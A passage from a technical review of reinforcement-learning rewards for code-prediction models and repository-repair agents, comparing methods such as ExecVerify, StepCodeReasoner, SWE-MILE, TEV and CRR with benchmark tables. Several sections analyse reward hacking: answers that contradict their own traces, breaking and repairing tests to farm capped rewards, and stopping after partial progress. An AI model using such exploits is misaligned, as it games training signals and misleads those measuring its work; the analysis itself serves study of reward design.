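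The second level is meant to reward steps that make later ones possible, but the formula depends only on whether the later predictions were right. In the paper's example, the first five printed values come from five separate arguments, so getting one right doesn't help with the next. Wang and colleagues show a higher training reward with the second level than without it, but don't report its effect on any benchmark.

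### Better at predicting code

Both teams used CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions for which a model predicts the output or finds a suitable input. They also used prediction tasks from LiveCodeBench, and REval, which tests whether a model knows which lines run, what values variables have, which line comes next and what the program outputs. Each team compared its full method with a run that had the same kind of supervised training but a reward only for the final answer. All figures are percentages:

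| Task | ExecVerify, final answer only | ExecVerify, with states | StepCodeReasoner, final answer only | StepCodeReasoner, with states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, output | 83.5 | 85.6 | 88.0 | 91.6 |
| CRUXEval, input | 84.3 | 81.0 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, output | 81.0 | 82.3 | 84.5 | 88.4 |
| REval, lines run | 84.4 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| REval, variable values | 67.2 | 74.5 | 69.1 | 82.3 |
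| REval, next line | 51.4 | 73.0 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| REval, output | 82.3 | 83.2 | 80.1 | 91.8 |

ExecVerify's average score rose from 76.3% to 80.8%, but about nine tenths of the gain came from predicting variable values and the next line, which are what its training questions ask about. Output prediction improved by only one or two points, and input prediction got worse.

In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the policy mainly learned to answer the kind of question it was rewarded for. When they rewarded only control-flow answers, it scored 74.7% on the next line and 68.8% on variable values. When they rewarded only data-flow answers, it scored 54.6% on the next line and 75.7% on variable values.

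StepCodeReasoner's gains are more evenly spread. It averaged 82.9% on REval, compared with 72.3% for CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model trained with rewards for final answers. However, StepCodeReasoner was tested on code that already contained print statements. On the original code, it scored 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0% and 77.7%. The paper gives no REval score without the print statements.

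The run rewarded only for the final answer is therefore a better baseline. It averaged 71.2% on REval. But the paper reports two scores for this baseline on CRUXEval output prediction, 88.0% and 84.5%, so the gain from state rewards there could be 3.6 or 7.1 points.

### Better at writing it?

For code generation, Tang and colleagues compared several kinds of preparation for ExecVerify's unit-test stage:

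| Training before the unit-test stage | Average of nine code-generation scores |
|---|---|
| None | 53.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 54.6% |
| Supervised training, then final answers | 54.9% |
| Supervised training, then final answers and states | 57.1% |

The last two runs used the same programs and differed in whether the reward included states. State rewards added 2.2 points on average and raised seven of the nine scores. This is the best evidence that the skill transfers to writing code, although the team reports no repeated runs. Over unit-test training alone, the average gain is 3.2 points and the largest is 10.1. The paper gives the largest as 5.9, but that is the gain on MBPP over the original model.

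The paper also illustrates the transfer with a problem about substrings in which at least one character appears a given number of times. The model trained on final answers wrote code that required every character to appear that often, while ExecVerify's code was correct. That error came from misreading the problem, which learning to predict variable values wouldn't obviously prevent.

The evidence from StepCodeReasoner is weaker, because the paper gives no code-generation scores for the run that rewarded only the final answer. StepCodeReasoner averaged 64.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for the original model. On HumanEval, the gain was about three problems. CodeReasoner scored 62.6%, slightly worse than the original model. Jiang and colleagues also found that CodeReasoner predicted outputs much better than its base model (78.5% against 60.8%) but wrote code no better (57.7%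 against 57.8%).

A model can get much better at predicting what programs do without getting better at writing them. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with and without descriptions of program runs, using the same training budget. The descriptions raised its score on CRUXEval output prediction from 48.5% to 75.5%, but its code-writing scores barely changed, going from 63.4% to 63.2% on MBPP and from 41.4% to 41.3% on LiveCodeBench.

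Prediction helped when a model used it to check its own work. Maimon and colleagues trained CWM, an open model from Meta, both to solve competition problems and to predict outputs. Its first attempts solved 57.8% of one set of problems, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. After the model predicted its programs' results on the public tests and revised the programs, it solved 63.2%.

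*Do Code Semantics Help?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also found little benefit from adding traces to supervised training. In seven of nine comparisons, a model trained without traces had the best code-generation score, though that count includes models with no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with traces had mixed results against otherwise similar fine-tuning without them. One trace format, which writes variable values into the code as comments, did better in six of the nine comparisons.

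These two negative results come from supervised training, where a model imitates descriptions of a run and gets no reward for correct states. The clearest gains in writing code come from ExecVerify and CodeRL+, which also use unit tests, either after the prediction task or alongside it. Even then, only part of the improvement in prediction carries over to writing code. CodeRL+ beat GRPO by 19 points at predicting outputs but by only 2.8 at writing code.

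### Right answers with wrong states

Under a reward for the final answer alone, a policy can predict the right output after getting the intermediate values wrong. The StepCodeReasoner paper says its method effectively eliminates this. As evidence, it compares the accuracy of the printed values with that of the final answers on CRUXEval:

| Training | Intermediate values correct | Final answers correct |
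|---|---|---|
| CodeReasoner-7B | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| Supervised, then final-answer reward | 66.3% | 84.5% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

State rewards clearly made wrong intermediate values less common, as one would expect from training on those values directly. But 19.3% of StepCodeReasoner's intermediate values were still wrong, compared with 8.4% of its final answers. If every program had the same number of print statements, at least a tenth of all intermediate values would be wrong but belong to responses with a correct final answer.

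Inconsistent responses can also still score higher than consistent ones. In one of the paper's examples, a response gets three of six printed values wrong, including the return value, but gives the right final answer and scores 1.48 out of 2. Another response also gets three values wrong, but its final answer follows from those mistakes and is therefore wrong too, so it scores only 0.48. The interpreter checks the values and the answer separately, so a policy that has made a mistake gains a full point by giving a right answer that contradicts its own trace. ExecVerify has the same weakness, as response C shows.

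Even if the predicted states agreed with the answer, that also wouldn't prove that the model used them to reach it. A stronger test would change one of the predicted values and see whether the answer changes accordingly, but neither team reports such a test. Nothing checks the explanations between predictions either. Wang and colleagues suggest using a PRM for these, but GPT-4o judged predicted states correctly only 72.6% of the time, so a learned judge would reintroduce errors that the interpreter avoids.

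### Short programs with repeatable results

ExecVerify's training programs average about ten lines and mainly use built-in types. For a test on code that uses libraries, Tang and colleagues excluded tasks with random numbers, files or databases, because the correct answer might change from run to run. On the remaining 241 tasks, the model trained with state rewards scored 64.7%, about five tasks more than the model trained on final answers, which scored 62.5%.

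StepCodeReasoner leaves out programs that print more than ten lines. It never prints inside a loop, so it can check the value after the loop but not whether the policy followed each pass correctly. Its results also depend on where the print statements are. Removing a random fifth of them from the training programs lowered the average score after supervised training by 3.8 points.

Predicting every printed value also makes responses longer. StepCodeReasoner used about 470 tokens per CRUXEval answer, compared with 310 for CodeReasoner. Some calculations remain difficult however long the response is, and Maimon and colleagues name multiplying large numbers as a main weakness of simulated execution. None of these methods has been tried on whole repositories, where a run can pass through many files and much of the program's state may be outside the code the model is reading.

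## Measuring an agent's progress through a repository

The prediction tasks in the previous section use short, self-contained programs. A software agent works on a whole repository, usually starting from a description of a bug. It searches for the code involved, reads files, edits them, runs tests and submits the result. In *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026), six older models averaged between 17 and 65 steps per task on SWE-bench Verified.

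An outcome-only reward gives every step in an agent's attempt the same reward. An agent that fixes half of a bug and then runs out of time gets no credit for its useful steps, and if every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gets no reward signal from that group.

Unlike a half-written function, a repository often still runs after an agent edits it, so a trainer can test it partway through a task and see whether the edit helped.

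### Rewarding the change in progress

Suppose a trainer has a measure Φ that scores the state of a run between 0 and 1. An agent starts at 0 and makes this progress:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after the step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Change | +0.3 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | 1 |

If the trainer gave the agent its progress score as a reward at every step, the agent would receive 2.9 in total, but it could get more by reaching a score of 0.8 and then doing nothing for ten steps. If the trainer rewarded only improvements, the agent could collect rewards by repeatedly breaking and repairing a test.

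Potential-based shaping avoids both problems by rewarding the change in progress, including losses. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The reward for step t is

r_t = Φ(s_t) − Φ(s_{t−1})

where s_t is the state after the step. (The original formula multiplies Φ(s_t) by a discount factor for future rewards, which is 1 here.) Each intermediate value enters the total once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the last and first values remain, and the rewards in the table add up to 1 − 0 = 1. Dropping from 0.8 to 0.5 and climbing back earns −0.3 + 0.3 = 0, however often the agent does it.

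Ng and colleagues proved that this reward leaves the best policy unchanged if the final state always has a potential of zero. In the example, submitting at a potential of 1 would then give a reward of -1, and submitting at 0.5 would give -0.5, so both runs would total 0. Because every run gets the same total, the extra reward can't make one strategy better than another. If the final state keeps its value instead, the two runs total 1 and 0.5, and the policy is rewarded for partial progress for its own sake.

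This condition is awkward for GRPO. If a trainer sums each run's rewards and then compares the runs, every total in an all-fail group is 0, so the group still provides no signal. To learn from such totals, the trainer has to let the final state keep its value, which means giving up the guarantee.

### SWE-MILE: relevant files and target tests

In September 2026, a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tencent presented two measures of an agent's progress in *SWE-MILE*. One tracks which relevant files the agent has seen. These are usually the files that the reference fix changes. A file counts as 0 until the agent finds it, 0.2 once its path has appeared in search results, and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The score is the average over all relevant files. Reopening a file or failing to read one doesn't raise the score.

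The other measure tracks tests. Each repair task has target tests, which fail at first and should pass after the fix, and a larger set of tests that already pass and should continue to. If p is the fraction of target tests that now pass and b is the fraction of the other tests that now fail, the score is

Φ_tests = p − 0.1·[b > 0] − 0.5·b

where [b > 0] is 1 if the agent has broken anything and 0 otherwise. The overall progress is 0.05 times the file score plus 0.2 times the test score, so a complete repair is worth at most 0.25.

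Suppose a bug involves two files, `cart.py` and `tax.py`, and the task has two target tests and 100 tests that already pass:

| Step | File score | Test score | Progress | Change | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists both files | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 | 0.045 |
| 2. Agent reads `cart.py` | 0.6 | 0 | 0.030 | +0.020 | 0.055 |
| 3. Edit fixes one target test, breaks two others | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.108 | +0.078 | 0.101 |
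| 4. Agent reads `tax.py` | 1 | 0.39 | 0.128 | +0.020 | 0.042 |
| 5. Edit makes all tests pass | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | +0.122 | 0.122 |

The credit for a step is its own change plus a fifth of the later changes, each discounted by a further 10% for every step in between. Reading `cart.py` earns 0.055 instead of 0.020 because successful edits soon followed. Invalid tool calls also receive a format penalty, which the example leaves out.

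With the plain pass rate, the same run would start at 98.0%, fall to 97.1% after the third step and end at 100%, so the whole repair would add only two percentage points. The team notes that repair tasks typically have 10 or even 100 times as many already-passing tests as target tests, so a plain pass rate barely changes when the agent fixes a fault or introduces one. Scoring the two sets of tests separately gives fixes more weight, and the fixed penalty of 0.1 does the same for new faults.

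The team also trained agents to write whole repositories from a specification. These tasks have hundreds or thousands of acceptance tests, so passing one more would hardly change the fraction that pass. The system therefore gives 0.1 for each newly passing test, up to 0.3 per step, and subtracts up to 0.6 for tests that a step breaks. It doesn't use the file measure for these tasks.

Limiting the reward or penalty for a single step weakens the protection that shaping provides, because gains and losses no longer cancel out. An edit that makes 30 tests pass earns 0.3, but ten edits that each make three tests pass earn 3 in total. An agent could also break 60 tests in one edit, losing 0.6, and then restore them three at a time for a total of 6. Training wouldn't directly encourage the edit that broke them, because delayed credit can return at most 0.54 of the 0.6, which leaves that edit with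 a small penalty.

### Testing in a second sandbox

Running the tests after every edit could slow training considerably. SWE-MILE reduces the delay by testing in a second sandbox while the agent continues in the first. When an action changes the repository, the system queues it, repeats it in the second sandbox, and runs the tests there. The agent doesn't wait for the result because only the training algorithm uses it.

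In one training run on repair tasks, the agent took about 47 turns per rollout and changed the repository about four times. Each round of tests took 7.3 seconds, and repeating the agent's action took another 1.8. This added about 36 seconds of work per rollout, but the system waited only 2.1 seconds for it at the end. The work ran on processors and memory that would otherwise have been mostly idle while the GPUs generated text.

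For whole repositories, one round of tests took about five minutes and a rollout needed about 27 rounds, so a run that took the agent 29 minutes required more than two hours of testing. The team used four extra sandboxes per rollout and combined the tests for consecutive edits to the same files. Even so, testing had finished by the end of the agent's run in only 35% of rollouts, and in 96% by the time the whole batch of rollouts was complete. An outcome-only run could have used some of that processor time to test more rollouts, though it would also have needed more GPU time to generate them.

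The method also relies on the second sandbox reaching the same state as the first. Repeating a file edit usually produces the same state, but repeating a request to a live website might not.

### What SWE-MILE added to outcome rewards

To train on repairs, the team started from Qwen3.5-9B and used 1,952 tasks with 16 rollouts each. It tested the agents on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and the 731 public tasks of the harder SWE-bench Pro. These are average success rates over four attempts per task:

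| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average turns, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without either measure | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| SWE-MILE with files only | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| SWE-MILE with tests only | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| Full SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

The full method beat GRPO by 5.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, but it also computes the outcome advantage with RLOO instead of GRPO's formula. The third row uses RLOO too, so it is a better baseline. Compared with that row, the progress measures added 4.4 and 4.6 points. Most of this gain came from the tests, as expected from their larger weight.

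*SWE-MILE* reports the best score among checkpoints evaluated every five training steps, and mentions no repeated training runs. Its method probably helps, since the gains were similar on two benchmarks, but the extra one or two points from the file measure could be due to chance. A method that used a language model to grade runs against a rubric scored lower than *SWE-MILE*'s, at 60.5% and 36.6%.

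Outcome-only training made agents' runs much longer, while SWE-MILE kept them at about their original length. The SWE-MILE paper suggests that step credit discourages aimless actions, which seems plausible because useless steps no longer get the same advantage as useful ones. But the rewards also differed when an agent ran out of turns or context and its code still passed. Outcome-only training gave 0.6, while SWE-MILE gave the fraction of the run completed when the tests first passed. An agent that fixed the bug at turn 50 and kept working until turn 200 received only 0.25. This lower reward for working long after a fix may also have kept SWE-MILE's runs shorter.

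For whole-repository tasks, the team trained a 35-billion-parameter model. On the 104 tasks in NL2Repo-Bench, it scored 25.7% before training, 28.0% after training with GRPO and 33.1% after training with SWE-MILE. On a second set of 50 tasks, SWE-MILE scored 3.4 points higher than GRPO.

For repair tasks, SWE-MILE discards groups in which every rollout fails before it updates the policy, and tries those tasks again later. Its gains on SWE-bench therefore come from better credit assignment in groups that contain both passes and failures, although its credits could also provide a signal in all-fail groups because the method adds them to the outcome advantage. For whole repositories, it keeps a group if the rollouts pass different numbers of tests, unless nearly all their tests pass or nearly all fail. The policy can therefore learn from these groups even when no rollout succeeds completely.

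### TEV: learning when no run finishes

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward designed specifically for groups of runs that all fail. Its agents do long synthetic tasks in a terminal, such as building a clean sales database from six months of messy shop records, rather than repairing existing repositories. Before training, Qwen3.8-27B fully solved only 3.2% of these tasks. In 52% of its runs, it used up its context before submitting anything.

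The tasks come from generator programs. Each program first creates a complete and correct set of data, along with the stages needed to process it. It then writes the data to files and damages them in known ways, for instance by duplicating or deleting records. Because the program has the undamaged data, it can compute what the agent's files should contain after each stage. Hu and colleagues produced 1,170 training tasks this way.

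The progress measure is a weighted sum of scores for the stages. Each stage also depends on earlier ones, and its score can't exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on:

Φ(s) = Σ w_v · min(score of v and of all its prerequisites)

Suppose a task consists of loading records (weight 0.3), matching orders to customers (0.5) and writing a summary (0.2). An agent loads everything correctly, matches half of the orders and produces a correct-looking summary. The summary earns only half its weight because it depends on the matching, so the agent's progress is 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.65. This stops the agent from earning full credit for a plausible summary of bad data.

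The total reward for a run is

R = 1 + 0.25·Φ(s_T) if the agent passes, and 0.25·Φ(s_T) if it fails

where s_T is the state in which the run ends. Hu and colleagues deliberately let this state keep its value, which gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In exchange, they can rank failures. In one group of eight runs on a sales database, none passed. Two agents submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of context, and one built the complete database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward would give all eight the same 0, while TEV's reward can tell them apart.

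Every passing run still outscores every failing one. The progress measure reaches 1 whenever the result satisfies the final check, so a passing run earns 1.25. A failing run can earn at most 0.25.

During training, each turn receives credit for the rewards still to come, compared with the same turn in other runs of the task. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model with several rewards, then tested it on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The mean score includes partial credit, and every task allowed five attempts:

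| Reward in training | Mean score | Mean best score of five | Tasks fully solved in at least one of five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 6% | |
| Pass or fail | 0.25 | 0.32 | 6% | 16.7 |
| Pass or fail + level of progress | 0.29 | 0.35 | 6% | 9.7 |
| Pass or fail + change in progress | 0.29 | 0.40 | 11% | 9.0 |

Training with a pass-or-fail reward brought no improvement, which fits the problem Hu and colleagues set out to solve. The progress reward mostly improved partial scores, which is good evidence that the policy learned to get further. The evidence that it learned to finish is weak, because the rise from 6% to 11% is a single additional task and the share of single attempts that fully succeeded rose only from 6% to 7%.

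Rewarding agents for their level of progress instead of for the change in progress caused more of them to run out of context before they could submit. An agent with a high score can keep collecting reward at every step without doing anything new.

The team also trained larger models. On 18 computing tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the 27-billion-parameter model's success rate per attempt rose from 4% to 10%, and the number of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts rose from three to five. On the 89 tasks of the easier Terminal-Bench 2.1, its success rate rose from 76.4% to 79.4%, while the 9-billion-parameter model's rose from 17.8% to 22.7%. These figures compare each model with itself before training. Hu and colleagues give benchmark scores for training with a pass-or-fail reward only at the smallest size, so the results don't show how much of the larger models' gains came from the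 progress reward rather than from training on the new tasks.

Training a 320-billion-parameter model in the same way raised its success rate per attempt on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks from 29% to 37%, but did not raise the share of tasks it solved at least once in five attempts. The agent became more reliable on tasks it could already solve.

### RLVP: when there is no progress to measure

A progress measure can rank failed runs only if some get further than others. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this through the variance of rewards within a group. If O is the outcome, Φ the progress and β its weight, then

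Var(O + β·Φ) = Var(O) + β²·Var(Φ) + 2β·Cov(O, Φ)

When every run in a group fails, O is the same for all of them, so only β²·Var(Φ) remains. If the runs also make the same progress, that term is 0 too, and GRPO gets no learning signal.

Li and Shi looked at 48 software repair tasks from SWE-bench with fixes in a single file. In two thirds of them, only one failing test had to pass, so a progress reward based on the fraction of such tests fixed could only be 0 or 1. On the remaining tasks, a 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts and fixed no target test in any of them, so the reward would have been 0 every time.

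Some of SWE-MILE's target sets may contain only one test. For those sets, the test measure can't rank failed runs by how many target tests they fixed, but it can still show which edit made the test pass in a successful run. SWE-MILE's base model solved 53.6% of SWE-bench Verified before training, so it could already make progress on many repairs.

Li and Shi tried rewarding the working habits of agents that make no measurable progress. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-smith, a collection of real codebases with artificially introduced bugs. They rewarded the agent for running tests and for making an edit that the system could verify, and penalized it for repeating a failed command and for leaving an edit untested. These rewards and penalties follow simple rules about the agent's actions, so the agent can receive them even when no part of its repair is right.

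They ran the experiment twice with each reward. The model solved almost no tasks under either, so outcome-only training had almost nothing to work with. The figures for the process reward are averages over the last three training iterations:

| Reward | Productive actions per run | Test runs per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | about 1.5 in both experiments, unchanged from the start | |
| Outcome + process | 6.5 and 11.4 | 7.6 and 12.9 |

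Repeated errors and untested edits also became rarer with the process reward, while outcome-only training left the agent's behaviour almost unchanged. Li and Shi acknowledge that the process reward directly rewarded some of the actions that increased. They regard the decline in penalised behaviour as less circular evidence, but the reward targeted that behaviour too. The result shows that a policy can learn from groups of attempts that all fail, but not that it learned anything that helps it fix bugs, since the number of solved tasks stayed at about zero. Li and Shi suggest that better working habits might lead to successful repairs in a more capable model, but they didn't test this.

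The progress reward worked better in theorem proving, where a proof checker can count the goals that remain. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this reward reached a 90% success rate in 4.4 iterations on average, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training. With either method, the model eventually solved almost every problem, so the progress reward made learning faster rather than raising the final success rate.

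This comparison used five runs per reward, but one outcome-only run failed and was left out of the average. An earlier experiment with single runs showed a much larger speed-up, but when Li and Shi repeated the same setup, the outcome-only run did better. That is a reason for caution about SWE-MILE's and TEV's smaller differences, since the papers don't report repeating the training.

Some useful actions may never occur in any rollout. Li and Shi built a task in which an agent had to read an access file and request permission before changing a protected file. If it skipped this, the change silently failed. The untrained model never read the access file, so it never received the reward for doing so, and every method that relied on rewards alone stayed at zero. Adding one demonstration of the right procedure led to perfect success on new versions of the task. When an agent never takes a necessary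 action, a few demonstrations may help more than a more detailed reward.

### What the measures need to know

SWE-MILE's file measure requires a reference fix or another list of relevant files. An agent might solve the problem in a different file, for example by changing the code that calls a faulty function instead of the function itself. It would then lose some of the file credit but would still earn credit from the test measure. The file measure's small weight, 0.05, limits this bias towards the reference. The test measure requires a list of which test results should change and which should stay the same, and the system needs separate code to read test results in each programming language.

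TEV needs much more, because someone has to define a task's correct intermediate results. The generator can do this for a synthetic database, but an ordinary repository has no record of how it should look halfway through a repair. Hu and colleagues also excluded tasks without a knowable correct answer, such as open-ended requests to improve something. Within their tasks, the agent doesn't have to follow a prescribed sequence of commands, and two runs that end with the same files earn the same progress reward.

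The action rewards in Li and Shi's repair experiment need neither a reference fix nor knowledge of intermediate results. In simpler file-handling tasks, three general rules based on what each tool does worked almost as well as rules written by hand. But the action rewards have the weakest connection to a successful repair.

Each measure can reward an agent that never solves its task. With SWE-MILE, an agent can earn reward by opening the relevant files and fixing an easy target test, then stop. If one of 16 runs passes, each failing run has an outcome advantage of about −0.07. An edit in a failing run that fixes half of the target tests without breaking anything earns 0.10, so training makes that edit slightly more likely. If eight runs pass, the outcome advantage of a failing run is −0.53, and the same edit becomes less likely. Partial progress therefore has the most influence on hard tasks,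 where a partial fix may or may not lead to a full solution.

The team found that giving either measure too much weight reduced the success rate, more sharply for the test measure. The team suggests that strong progress rewards may discourage the agent from exploring.

TEV gives any single pass a higher reward than any single failure, but training increases the average reward over many attempts. A strategy that passes once in ten attempts and makes no progress in the others would average 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125. A strategy that never passes but always reaches a progress of 0.6 would average 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, so training could favor it over the one that sometimes passes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals can happen when a policy's results vary.

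They also checked each training task against 14 ways of gaming it, including empty output and copies of the input files, and required that none of them earn any progress. These checks can catch fake work, but they can't prevent an agent from doing the first stages properly and never finishing. The agent that built a complete database without submitting it earned 0.25, the highest possible reward for a failure. In a group where no run passes, training would make that agent's actions more likely, including its failure to submit.

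An agent rewarded for working habits can make small edits and run tests indefinitely without getting closer to a fix. In the file-handling tasks, Li and Shi found that keeping the process reward after the agent had learned the rules made runs unnecessarily long. Gradually removing the reward protected the final success rate.

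## Valuing a step by branching from it

The progress measures in the previous section require a list of target tests or the correct intermediate files. A trainer who has only the final tests can still value a step by returning to the moment before it, having the agent do something else, and running both versions to the end. The step is worth the difference in how often they succeed:

value of a step = pass rate after the step − pass rate after an alternative

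Branching from a step requires an environment that the trainer can save partway through a run and restore later. PSGPO also completes the same prefix many times, but uses the results to train a scorer. Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR), a method for agents that repair repositories, uses such results directly to update the policy.

### What four runs can show

Suppose an agent edits a file. The trainer lets it continue four times from the edited state, and three of the runs pass. The trainer then restores the earlier state and has the agent make a different edit, and one of the four runs from there passes. The estimated value of the original edit is 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5.

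Four runs on each side give a noisy estimate, with a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 4 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 4), or about 0.31. A 95% confidence interval from Newcombe's method, which is designed for small samples, runs from −0.14 to +0.79, so the edit could be slightly worse than the alternative. If both edits had a true success rate of 50%, a gap of at least two passes would appear in 29% of comparisons. With 16 runs on each side and the same pass rates, the interval would run from +0.15 to +0.71, but valuing that one step would take 32 runs.

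Training doesn't need a reliable value for every step, because random errors partly cancel over thousands of updates, though systematic errors don't.

### CRR: one replay for each chosen step

Li and colleagues use very few runs per step. They sample what follows the agent's action only once, from its original run, and use a single replay to sample what follows an alternative.

CRR chooses up to four steps from each finished run. It gives each step the score

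score = H · (1 + 0.6 · type)

where H is the policy's average uncertainty about the tokens of its action. The type is 1 for a file edit, 0.75 for a shell command, 0.25 for running selected tests and 0 for reading a file. An edit with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 0.8 and ranks above a file read with an uncertainty of 0.7. CRR skips steps with an uncertainty of 0.4 or less, where the policy had little doubt about what to do.

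For each chosen step, CRR restores the repository and the conversation to their state just before the action. The policy proposes a new action, and CRR rejects any proposal identical to the original. The policy then continues until it submits a patch or reaches the 50-turn limit. The replay scores 1 if it passes the hidden tests and 0 if it fails.

The advantage of the chosen step is the original run's result minus the replay's result. Every other step gets the original result minus the group's average. If three of eight original runs pass, the average is 0.375 and the possible advantages are:

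| Original run | Steps not chosen | Chosen step, replay fails | Chosen step, replay passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | +0.625 | +1 | 0 |
| Fails | −0.375 | 0 | −1 |

In the example with true pass rates of 75% and 25%, a single pair of runs would give +1 in 56% of cases, 0 in 38% and −1 in 6%, which still averages to +0.5.

CRR can learn from an all-fail group because a chosen step gets −1 if its replay passes. This penalty discourages the original action but doesn't directly reinforce the one that worked, since the policy doesn't train on the replay. A chosen step in a failing run can't earn a positive advantage, however useful it was. For example, an agent that finds the faulty code but later breaks the patch gets at most 0 for finding it, though that is better than the −0.375 it would otherwise receive.

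In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to fix a numerical-precision bug. At turn 3 it reads the test file, finds the relevant tolerance there, and then submits a correct patch. In the replay it reads the documentation instead, never finds the tolerance, and fails. The decision to read the test file gets +1. Li and colleagues point out that one such pair of runs doesn't prove that the decision caused the success.

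They also logged 20,000 replays. In 12%, the alternative action was immediately invalid, for instance because of a malformed command. The average differences they report for the other replays imply that about three quarters of those ended with the same result as the original run, so the chosen step got an advantage of 0. Much of CRR's effect may therefore come from giving no reward or penalty to steps that GRPO would have rewarded or penalised along with the rest of the run.

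The same figures imply that the original action beat the alternative by about 0.18 on average. One likely reason is that CRR forbids the original action in the replay, which often rules out the policy's best option. The advantages of CRR's chosen steps skew positive, whereas GRPO's average zero within a group, so training with CRR tends to reinforce whatever the policy did at those steps. That could make the policy less varied, but the test results show no sign of it. CRR solved 57.7% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 53.8% for GRPO.

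*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026) handles noise differently. It tries several alternatives from each restored state, trains on all of them, and compares each with the others from that state, which removes the noise from earlier steps. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which builds training data for tool-using agents, has the policy always pick its most likely token after the branch, so only the decision at the branch is random. The comparison then depends on a single way of continuing, and another might have reversed the result.

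### Results with equal training time

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 3,472 repair tasks, three times with each method:

| Comparison | GRPO | CRR |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, equal number of original rollouts | 36.4% | 41.7% |
| SWE-bench Live, same models | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| SWE-rebench, same models | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, equal training time | 36.7% | 41.7% |

In the first three rows, CRR used about 70% more GPU time than GRPO because of the branching. In the last row, both trained for 40 hours, and GRPO completed 37,824 rollouts to CRR's 24,000. GRPO had almost stopped improving by then and gained only 0.6 points in the last 20 hours. CRR's five-point lead is large compared with the variation between training runs, which was under one point in the main comparison. However, GRPO still used groups of eight, so the result doesn't show how it would perform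 with the larger groups that Pu and colleagues recommend.

A separate experiment tested whether the gain came from the credit or from having more runs to choose from. A control made the same replays, but replaced the original run with the best replay whenever that replay did better, then trained with ordinary GRPO. With 48 GPU-hours each, GRPO scored 33.3%, the control 34.4% and CRR 36.2%, averaged over three training runs. Using the replays for credit thus raised the score more than using them as better examples.

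Spreading the replays across more steps also seems to have been reasonable. One replay at each of four steps gave 36.2%, two replays at each of two steps gave 35.8%, and four replays at a single step gave 35.0%. The differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

After CRR training, incomplete repairs and patches that broke something else together fell from about 38% of all tasks to 21%. But failures that the automatic classifier couldn't categorize rose from none to 11%, so much of the apparent improvement may be a change in how failures look. Edits in the wrong place didn't become less common.

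### Restoring a sandbox and its surroundings

Branching increased the time for a batch of 64 rollouts from 100 to 171 seconds. Restoring the sandboxes accounted for 36 of the extra 71 seconds, more than the 28 the agent spent working in them. When Li and colleagues artificially doubled the overhead of branching in 48-GPU-hour runs, CRR's lead over GRPO fell from 2.8 points to 1.4, and quadrupling the overhead eliminated it.

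Sandbox designers describe the same constraint. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning copies sandboxes at every training step, so slow copying delays the whole process, and that branching methods must also copy them from arbitrary points midway through a run. Restoring files is the easier part, but it doesn't bring back what a debugger or other open program held in memory. According to *TimeTravelContainer* (2026), if a system has to relaunch such tools from saved files, agents either try fewer alternatives or use much more time and memory.

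Restoring a saved sandbox also doesn't undo changes made outside it. Suppose a test adds a customer to an external database. When the replay runs the test again, the test fails because the customer already exists, and CRR counts the failure against the alternative action. Because the replay always runs after the original, such leftover changes would consistently favour the original action, and averaging wouldn't remove the error.

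Li and colleagues ran each task's reference fix three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped the task if the results differed. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from the other. They installed packages from a frozen copy of the package index. For tests that contact websites, they recorded the responses once and replayed them, and they excluded tasks whose requests didn't match the recording.

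The check uses only the reference fix, so it can't detect unreliable behaviour that an agent's own patch introduces. If a patch makes one test fail at random 5% of the time, two runs that end with the same patch will get different results in 9.5% of cases. In those cases, a step that made no difference will get +1 or −1. CRR tolerated moderate noise of this kind. When the team replaced the output of 10% of replayed steps with output from other reruns, CRR's score fell from 36.2% to 34.8%, still above GRPO's 33.4%. Unlike the error caused by the leftover customer, this noise favoured neither side.

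### MURPHY: credit for a failure that led to a repair

Branching takes much less work when the state is only text, because there is no sandbox to restore. In *MURPHY* (2025), the policy writes eight programs for a problem, and the system runs the tests. For each program that fails any test, the system adds the program and its test results to the prompt, and the policy writes eight repairs. This produces a tree of up to 8 + 64 = 72 programs.

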